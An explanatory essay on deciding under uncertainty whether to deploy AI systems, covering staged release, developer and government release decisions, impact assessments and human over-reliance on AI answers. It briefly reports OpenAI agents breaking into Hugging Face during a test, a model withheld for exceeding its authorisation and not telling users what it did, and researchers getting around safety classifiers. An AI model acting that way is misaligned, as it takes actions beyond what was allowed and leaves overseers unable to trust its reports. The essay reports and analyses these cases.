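Under maximin, the insurer should withhold the agent, since that is the only option that can't lose money. Under minimax regret, it should run the trial. The choices differ because maximin ignores the 4 million that the insurer gives up by rejecting a sound agent, while minimax regret counts failing to earn 4 million as being as bad as losing it. Someone who uses maximin therefore worries mainly about false acceptance, while someone who uses minimax regret also worries about false rejection.

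Maximin is one reading of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. It is usually criticised as far too cautious. Under maximin, the insurer would withhold the agent even if a sound one earned 4 billion, as long as a trial could lose a single euro. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* finds that maximin is often too conservative for climate policy. But maximin can also favour the less cautious option when withholding has costs. If claims piled up after storms and cost the insurer 5 million, and even a trial would prevent the backlog, the worst result of withholding would be a loss of 5 million and maximin would favour the trial.

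The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version. Drawing on John Rawls, he argues that maximin makes sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and face outcomes under the other options that they could not accept. The insurer's case doesn't fit, because the directors care about earning 4 million and could survive losing 3 million. A model that might help someone start a pandemic fits better, though a developer would still have to justify giving so little weight to the medical research it might speed up.

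A stranger problem with minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the vendor offers the insurer a year-long audit of the agent, during which the agent handles no claims. The audit costs 1 million, always finds any fault, and pays the insurer 3 million if it finds one. The insurer would lose 1 million if the agent is sound and gain 2 million if it is faulty. That gain is now the best possible result with a faulty agent, so the trial's largest regret rises from 3 to 5. The audit's largest regret is also 5, and withholding stays at 4. Under minimax regret, the insurer should now withhold the agent rather than run the trial, even though it has turned down the audit and has learned nothing new about the agent.

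Supporters can answer that regret is supposed to depend on what else was possible. But that dependence makes the rule easy to manipulate, since a manager who wants a certain result can add an option to the list.

Both rules also ignore what the insurer knows about likelihood. Even if tests showed that only one agent in a thousand had a fault, minimax regret would still favour the trial and maximin would still favour withholding. The rules are most useful as a check when estimates are poor. A 2012 study in climate economics used minimax regret this way, applying it to uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how much damage warming does. The 2025 review concludes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a single robust answer.

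### Releasing in steps

The options so far assume that the insurer makes one choice for the whole year. It could instead run the trial for three months and, if nothing has gone wrong, deploy the agent fully for the remaining nine. Assuming that gains and losses build up evenly, a sound agent would earn 3.25 million over the year. If the agent is faulty and the trial exposes it, the insurer loses 0.75 million. The regret is 0.75 million in either case, well below the largest regret of 3 million for a year-long trial.

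The plan relies on the trial exposing the fault. If the trial misses it, the insurer loses 27.75 million. At the estimated 15% chance of a fault, the plan beats a year-long trial on average only if a three-month trial would expose more than about 44% of faults.

AI developers call this approach staged release. An early example is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February, the company published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave people several months to study the risks, but OpenAI alone couldn't decide how long it would last because others could train and publish similar models, as two researchers did before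 the full release.

OpenAI later argued for releasing models early and often, which it calls iterative deployment. It reasons that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory, and that society adapts better to a series of small changes than to one large one. In a 2025 statement on safety, the company said it had been so cautious with GPT-2 because it then imagined general AI arriving in a sudden leap. It now expects continuous progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

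That argument holds only if the next system resembles the last one enough for the lessons to apply. If a model gains a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked, people can learn little about it from a year of experience with the predecessor. Iterative deployment also can't prevent harm that occurs before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. And each release pressures competitors to release their own models sooner, which gives society less time to adapt.

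### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model with this kind of ability, Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, reports that it succeeded 84% of the time on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't release the model generally, but gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the summary, Anthropic's written scaling policy didn't require this restriction. This suggests that the company's staff saw a danger the policy didn't cover.

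The plan was to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also intended to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, where mistakes would do less damage. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the announcement on his blog, found the risks credible and thought it reasonable to go without access himself so that defenders had more time.

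On 2 June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic was expanding the programme to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme therefore covered at most about one in a thousand of them. Others also benefited, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, but a hospital with old custom-built software gained little.

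Anthropic added that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. A week later it released Fable 5 with classifiers that were meant to be strong enough. The company may have been close to finishing them, since it had said in May that it was making quick progress, but Amazon's researchers soon got around them. Two months with trusted partners had been a good test of how much the model helped defenders, but a much weaker test of whether the safeguards would stop attackers, because Anthropic had chosen partners it didn't expect to attack anyone.

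Restricting access creates its own dangers. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* warned that it concentrates power, since one private company could now break into much of the world's software. Restricting access also gives thieves a stronger reason to steal the model. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objected that the public was depending on the discretion of a few executives. A restricted release therefore needs strong protection against theft and someone other than the developer who can question the choice of partners, though these objections don't show that a public release in April would have been safer.

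### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

Anthropic can widen or narrow access to its models because they run on computers it controls or supervises. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes model release as a gradient from closed to open, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers open their models only as far as they can demonstrate safety. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that partly follows this idea.

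DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones and assigns it a separate tier for each risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be in the lowest tier for biological risks and the highest for cyberattacks.

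| Tier | How the model compares in one area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the model against DeepSeek's red lines, apply safeguards, get committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines |

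At L2, DeepSeek must also prefer safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing the model in stages, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

DeepSeek assesses its website and paid service separately from downloads, so it could offer a model online while keeping the weights private. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek does this because people who download the weights don't get the filters on its servers. The company must therefore turn those filters off when it tests any model it might publish. This is the right test because it examines the system that downloaders will have, but it may underestimate the danger if DeepSeek doesn't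 also retrain the model as a determined attacker would.

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes practical sense, because publishing a model adds little risk if attackers can already download an equally capable one. But the comparison also lets the standard loosen as other companies' models improve. A DeepSeek model can fall from L2 to L1 once another company publishes a stronger open-weight model, or from L3 to L2 when the frontier advances, without becoming any less dangerous. DeepSeek partly guards against this by requiring staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, and its red lines need not move as competitors advance.

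Those red lines are hard for outsiders to assess. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as saying it bases them mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The company documents the safety margin internally, and its approval committee has at least seven members from its own teams, who can invite outside experts. But DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of its test results and its reasons with each model.

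Even so, the policy is a clear change. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the documentation for the company's v3.2 model. Such omissions were common in China. The Bulgarian report cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models. How DeepSeek handles its first L3 model will be a better test of the policy than the policy's wording, because withholding the model would mean giving up the openness that made the company popular.

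### What a developer can't take back

Publishing weights is the one step in a staged release that nobody can reverse. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn, but Transformer reports that copies still circulate widely. A developer should run a model as an online service for months before publishing its weights, but will only learn how people behave when it can block requests and ban accounts. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, have instead released advanced models with weaker hacking abilities. That protection remains after the model is downloaded, though users may be able to train some of the ability back in.

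Small trials can also miss the harms that matter most. If an insurer's agent makes a serious mistake in one claim in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 claims will probably not include one. Other harms depend on scale. Criminals have little reason to study the agent while it handles a few hundred claims a month, but a trick that fools it becomes valuable once the agent pays out millions. A developer should treat each wider release as a new test, with staff watching for problems that the smaller release couldn't have shown.

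Even when a developer can withdraw a system, its users may have come to depend on it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and so many people complained that it soon restored the older model for paying users. A firm can also become dependent on a system by dismissing the people who used to do the work.

The insurer could keep a small reserve team of claims staff for 0.5 million a year. Suppose withdrawing the agent without the team would cost 5 million in late payments and emergency hiring, and having the team would avoid this cost. On average, the team is then worth paying for if the chance of having to withdraw the agent is above 10% a year. If nobody can estimate that chance, minimax regret favours keeping the team, because an unused team would waste 0.5 million, while lacking a needed one would cost 4.5 million more than keeping it. The insurer has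 to decide before it dismisses anyone, since experienced staff who leave may not come back.

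## Who should set the acceptable level of risk

So far, the insurer has counted only its own money in its calculations. The directors cannot learn from testing the agent whether they should count customers' losses too.

### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". A developer that declares a model safe enough to release takes this kind of risk, even if it presents the finding as purely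 technical.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One reason is that people use the same finding for different purposes. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, and the scientist who tests it may not know who will receive it. On this view, the insurer's tester should report that a passing agent has a 3.8% chance of a fault, and the directors should decide whether that risk is acceptable. Decision analysts divide the work the same way.

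Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who states a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct. Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in 2000. She argued that researchers make choices with consequences long before they calculate a probability, such as how to classify unclear evidence. In her main example, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes regulators less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to restrict a harmless exposure.

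Douglas argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but can't count as evidence themselves. A manager's wish for the claims agent to succeed, for example, is not evidence that it is sound.

### Counting the claimants

Suppose a faulty agent would cost customers 60 million euros a year under full deployment and 5 million in a trial. If the insurer adds these losses to its own, the total is 96 million under full deployment and 8 million in a trial.

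| Option | Agent is sound | Agent is faulty | Expected value at 15% | Expected value after a pass (3.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +4 | −96 | −11.00 | +0.23 |
| Limited trial | +1 | −8 | −0.35 | +0.66 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full deployment is now the best choice only when the chance of a fault is below 3.3%, and the trial is best only between 3.3% and 11.1%. At the same 15% chance, the insurer should therefore withhold the agent, whereas before it should have run the trial. If the agent passes the test, the insurer should run the trial instead of deploying it fully.

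But a director could object that customers also gain from a sound agent, because it pays them sooner. If faster payment is worth 2 million a year to them under full deployment and 0.5 million in a trial, the best choices are again a trial at 15%, though only by a small margin, and full deployment after a pass. Whoever decides which effects to count can therefore change the result without changing any probability.

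The tester faces the kind of choice Douglas described when deciding whether the agent's partly right answers on old claims count as errors. Suppose the original test used lenient grading, which catches 80% of faulty agents and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. Strict grading would catch 90% of faulty agents but wrongly fail 30% of sound ones. If only the insurer's money counts, lenient grading is better, because decisions based on it are worth 1.98 million a year, against 1.84 million with strict grading. If customers' losses count too, strict grading is better, at 0.94 million against 0.53 million. These figures leave out the gain from faster payment. A tester who reports a 3.8% chance of a fault, based on lenient grading, has therefore already made a choice that suits the insurer better than its customers.

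Jeffrey's defenders can say that the tester should report both sets of results. That would work here because there is only one choice to disclose. But people who test a frontier model make hundreds of such choices, and no board will read about all of them.

### Regulators, developers and the people affected

One argument for letting public authorities set the acceptable level of risk is that companies don't bear all the losses their systems cause. The insurer keeps the savings from its agent while customers bear most of the losses from a fault, so it has reason to take more risk than they would accept. A frontier model can also harm people who have never used it and have no contract with its developer. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They point out that governments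 don't let food and drug manufacturers alone judge whether their products are safe. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check whether companies respect them.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, proposes that the United States require an outside review of every frontier model and block the release of any model that fails. He acknowledges that developers release models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A government with the power to block releases could also use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Licensed private reviewers might be faster and less exposed to politics, but the companies they review would pay them. Sexton also notes that two draft laws would create such reviewers, but neither requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

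Others would leave the decision to developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, takes this position in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and says the warnings about AI are "becoming a panic". The best argument for his view is that developers know their systems far better than any regulator does, and that delay also causes harm. If a model could find flaws in hospital software, holding it back for review would leave those flaws unfixed for longer.

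OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra gives this view some support. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Jain also said that a model that keeps strictly within its instructions may give up too easily when a task gets difficult. Outsiders would have struggled to judge that tradeoff as well as the people who trained the model.

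But this expertise mostly concerns facts. OpenAI may know better than anyone how often a model exceeds its authority, but it has no special right to decide how much harm to strangers is acceptable in exchange for a more persistent assistant. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. Withholding one model shows that a company can apply a demanding standard, but not that it will do so when a rival is about to release something better.

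The people affected by a system may know things that both its builders and its regulators have missed. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had correctly claimed benefits. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Almost anyone with irregular work could have pointed out the mistake before the scheme began.

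Consulting people about each use also takes account of their different preferences. Some of the insurer's customers would accept a higher chance of error to be paid the same day, and the insurer could let them choose. Individual choice works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid, because an attack would affect everyone connected to the grid and a user can't accept that risk on their behalf.

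A sensible division would have developers estimate the risks, a public body set the limit for harms to outsiders, and affected people help shape particular uses. This resembles Jeffrey's division between scientists and decision-makers, and Douglas's objection to that division applies here too. If value judgements are built into the tests, a regulator who sees only the final estimate lets the developer set part of the limit. To avoid this, the regulator would also need to see how the developer graded the doubtful cases.

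### Impact assessments

Several governments require public bodies to assess an AI system's effects on people before using it. Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. Officials answer about 100 questions, such as how long the effects of a decision last, whether the department can reverse them and what safeguards it has. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high and irreversible impact. The department must publish the result.

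The level determines the safeguards. At Levels I and II, the system can make decisions alone. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Level III begins just above a score of 50%. If officials report enough safeguards, the scoring method reduces the score by 15%, so a system that starts at 55% drops to Level II and can make decisions alone. Because the Treasury Board set these numbers, departments can't choose their own thresholds, but each department still answers the questions about its own project.

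In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget governs federal agencies' high-impact uses of AI, such as deciding who receives a benefit. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. They must also seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. The official who accepts the remaining risk must sign the assessment, so at least one identifiable person is responsible for that decision.

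An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular use. The officer must explain in writing how following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver and publish a summary. The second ground is broad, and the officer who applies it also must promote AI within the agency.

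The European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain organisations first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then send the results to a regulator. They don't need the regulator's approval. The act's preamble suggests involving affected groups, but the duty doesn't require it. An insurer that uses an AI agent to settle small property claims wouldn't have to do an assessment.

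This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027. The assessment doesn't cover high-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys, which has until 2 August 2028 to meet the act's other requirements. No organisation has yet had to complete an assessment, so the EU has no record of compliance.

The North American record is patchy. In 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University could verify that the US government had carried out fewer than 40% of the requirements in two earlier executive orders and a law on AI. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 15 of 20 agencies had gaps or errors in their lists of AI uses. An agency that doesn't know where it uses AI can't assess the impact. In Canada, researchers had counted about 300 automated tools in government by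 2024, but departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. This gap doesn't prove that departments broke the rule, because many of the tools were older than the rule or made no decisions about people, and so didn't need an assessment. But the public could read an assessment for very few of the tools the researchers had found.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

When the US government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, it had published no standard for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the Commerce Department sent the order in a private letter, and that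 the order raised legal questions about whether the government can use export controls to regulate access to AI models.

Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all frontier releases. The government could have replied, following Rudner, that officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence of danger when a mistake could be very serious. Officials knew of a bypass within three days of the launch. But to use that argument, they would have to explain how serious a bypass must be to justify shutting down a product. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that governments and developers had no agreed standard.

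Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could discover it. Anthropic says the bypass Amazon found would score low on the first measure, because even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the only working attack demonstrated with it. A shared scale would help, but Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If a government adopted it unchanged, AI companies would be setting the standard for how serious failures of their own safeguards are.

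The government's next step suggests that it cared about who used the models as well as what they could do. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, by Bove's count. Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone until July. Officials may have trusted the approved users more than they trusted Fable's safeguards, but they never published that reasoning.

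Sexton criticises the government for acting on a tip from another company rather than a systematic evaluation. He also asks whether it would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, the same way. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time and had reportedly refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This doesn't prove that officials were punishing the company, but without a published standard they had no good way to show that they weren't. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to address security risks and to work with the government on future models. The administration didn't explain which test Fable 5 had failed on 12 June and passed by the end of the month.

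### The unpublished testing framework

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to make such decisions more orderly. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based partly on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

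The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. The White House settled on 30 days without publishing how it had weighed the danger of missing something against the drawbacks of delay.

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, published on 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".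 The public can't tell what standard Astra had to meet, or whether it met one.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and then sued for it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first response, in September, was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. On 30 October the government refused to release any part of another 30 records. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that these include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

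It is reasonable for the government to keep its hacking test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on the tests, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But the government could still publish how it decides that a model is too dangerous, who makes that decision, and how a developer can challenge it.

Secrecy can also favor large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the framework are large, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer may therefore have to plan a release without knowing what the government will look for, while its largest competitors know.

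The government's testing centre could have offered some independent scrutiny, but it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics will influence its findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and Sexton estimates it needs at least $100 million.

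## How an individual decides when to rely on an AI's answer

Whatever limits governments and developers set, users of an AI system still have to decide what to do with each answer. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a short piece of code can accept it, check it first, or ignore it and write her own. A doctor reading a suggested diagnosis has the same options, as does someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together. Reliance refers to these choices, regardless of how the user feels about the system.

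### When a check is worth its cost

A user should check an answer if the check prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the share of errors that checking catches, and c the cost of checking. Let L be the loss from an undetected error, meaning how much more it costs than an error caught in time. The user should check when

p × L × d > c

Suppose the programmer needs 5 minutes to test the code, the test catches every error, and an undetected error would take up 120 minutes of her time later. If p is the chance of an error, the test saves her 120p minutes on average, so she should run it whenever p is above 5/120, or 4.2%. If the test catches only half the errors, it saves her 60p minutes, and the threshold doubles to 8.3%. At a 6% chance of error, only the test that catches every error is worth running.

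The rule applies the value of information to a single answer, and the chance of error that justifies a check falls as the stakes rise. If an undetected error wasted 100 hours instead of two, a 5-minute check that caught every error would be worthwhile at any chance of error above 1 in 1,200. Someone who asks for a film recommendation has so little to lose that checking is a waste of time. The loss should also include harm to other people, such as a doctor's patients.

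To decide when to ignore the AI, the programmer has to compare using it with writing the code herself. Suppose she can write the code in 30 minutes without mistakes, and has to do so whenever she finds that the AI's version is wrong. With the good test, she should accept the AI's code without testing it if the chance of error is below 4.2%, test it if the chance is between 4.2% and 83%, and write her own above 83%. With the poor test, she should write her own above 28%. People who can't check an answer well therefore have reason to stop using an AI at a much lower chance of error than people who can.

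The hardest number to find is p, because it is the chance that this particular answer is wrong. A chatbot may answer 95% of questions correctly overall and still get about half of the questions on an obscure tax rule wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can rely on an AI's answers too much or too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and failing to use it when it would help "disuse". They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate work without properly considering how this affects people's performance. For example, a hospital that buys an AI tool and then halves the time radiologists have for each scan makes it harder for them to check the tool's answers, so it shares the blame when they stop checking.

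*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See described several ways in which trust can fail to match a system's abilities. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent model and a mediocre one almost equally. Functional specificity is how much a person's trust varies between the system's functions, for example by trusting a chatbot to correct grammar but not to supply references.

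*Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. Errors of omission are easier to overlook. A doctor who carefully checks each diagnosis on a chatbot's list may never think of the one it left out, and so may overestimate the share of errors her check catches.

An AI's fluent writing and stated confidence also mislead people. Clear prose used to be a fair sign of knowledge, because someone who didn't understand a subject usually struggled to write about it well, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Models are also often overconfident, particularly on specialised tasks, according to evidence cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

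Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and it sounds certain in 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A certain tone should lower the user's estimate of the chance of error only from 10% to 9%, still well above the programmer's threshold. A user who takes the tone as proof will skip a check she should make. It is less clear how much fluency contributes to people's over-reliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

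### What people do with advice

The broadest evidence predates current models. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

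The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research group used the same design to test both bird photograph classification and fake hotel review detection. On the bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human review may become less useful for accuracy as models improve. However, results varied too much between experiments to predict any particular case from the average.

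Doctors in one trial seem to have relied too little on a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model helped physicians diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Some of that gap may reflect how well the researchers wrote their prompts, but the doctors gained little from using a model that was better at the task than they were.

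*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists made the opposite mistake. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

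More recent experiments with chatbots have found similar over-reliance. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Many could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it scored 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access also raised confidence by about 12 points, even though roughly half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

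The fall of about 14 points in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's harm than the 80% figure, which overstates it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people were already inclined to give, and people without it missed more than half the questions.

The checking rule may also explain part of the result. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the comparison group earned no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to check. Another group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the comparison group. Because the researchers introduced payment and feedback together, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. Even with both, people followed most of the wrong answers they saw.

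Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, let physicians consult GPT-4o's suggestions on written cases. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and that about 70% chose to consult the model. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions were correct. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

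One trial in real clinics found no sign of this problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The doctors may have thought for themselves, or they may have ignored the chatbot, in which case they would have avoided its errors but also missed its help.

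GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little because the researchers chose which of its answers would be wrong. The high error rates matter more, because users of current models will meet fewer errors on many tasks. This makes accepting an answer more reasonable but may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Parasuraman and Riley list a system's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

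### Attempts to improve reliance

Researchers have often tried to help people judge AI advice by adding explanations to it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect on performance. But *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem. A worked calculation may do this by letting the user check each line, whereas a persuasive argument for the answer may not make it any easier to check.

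Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on high school graduates, who judged whether a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy the researchers reported.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
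|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. People who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements overall, because they accepted more of the correct answers. These results are weaker than the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so a difference of six or seven points could easily be chance. A user who fears missing an error more than rejecting a good answer still has some reason to ask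 a model for the case against its own conclusion.

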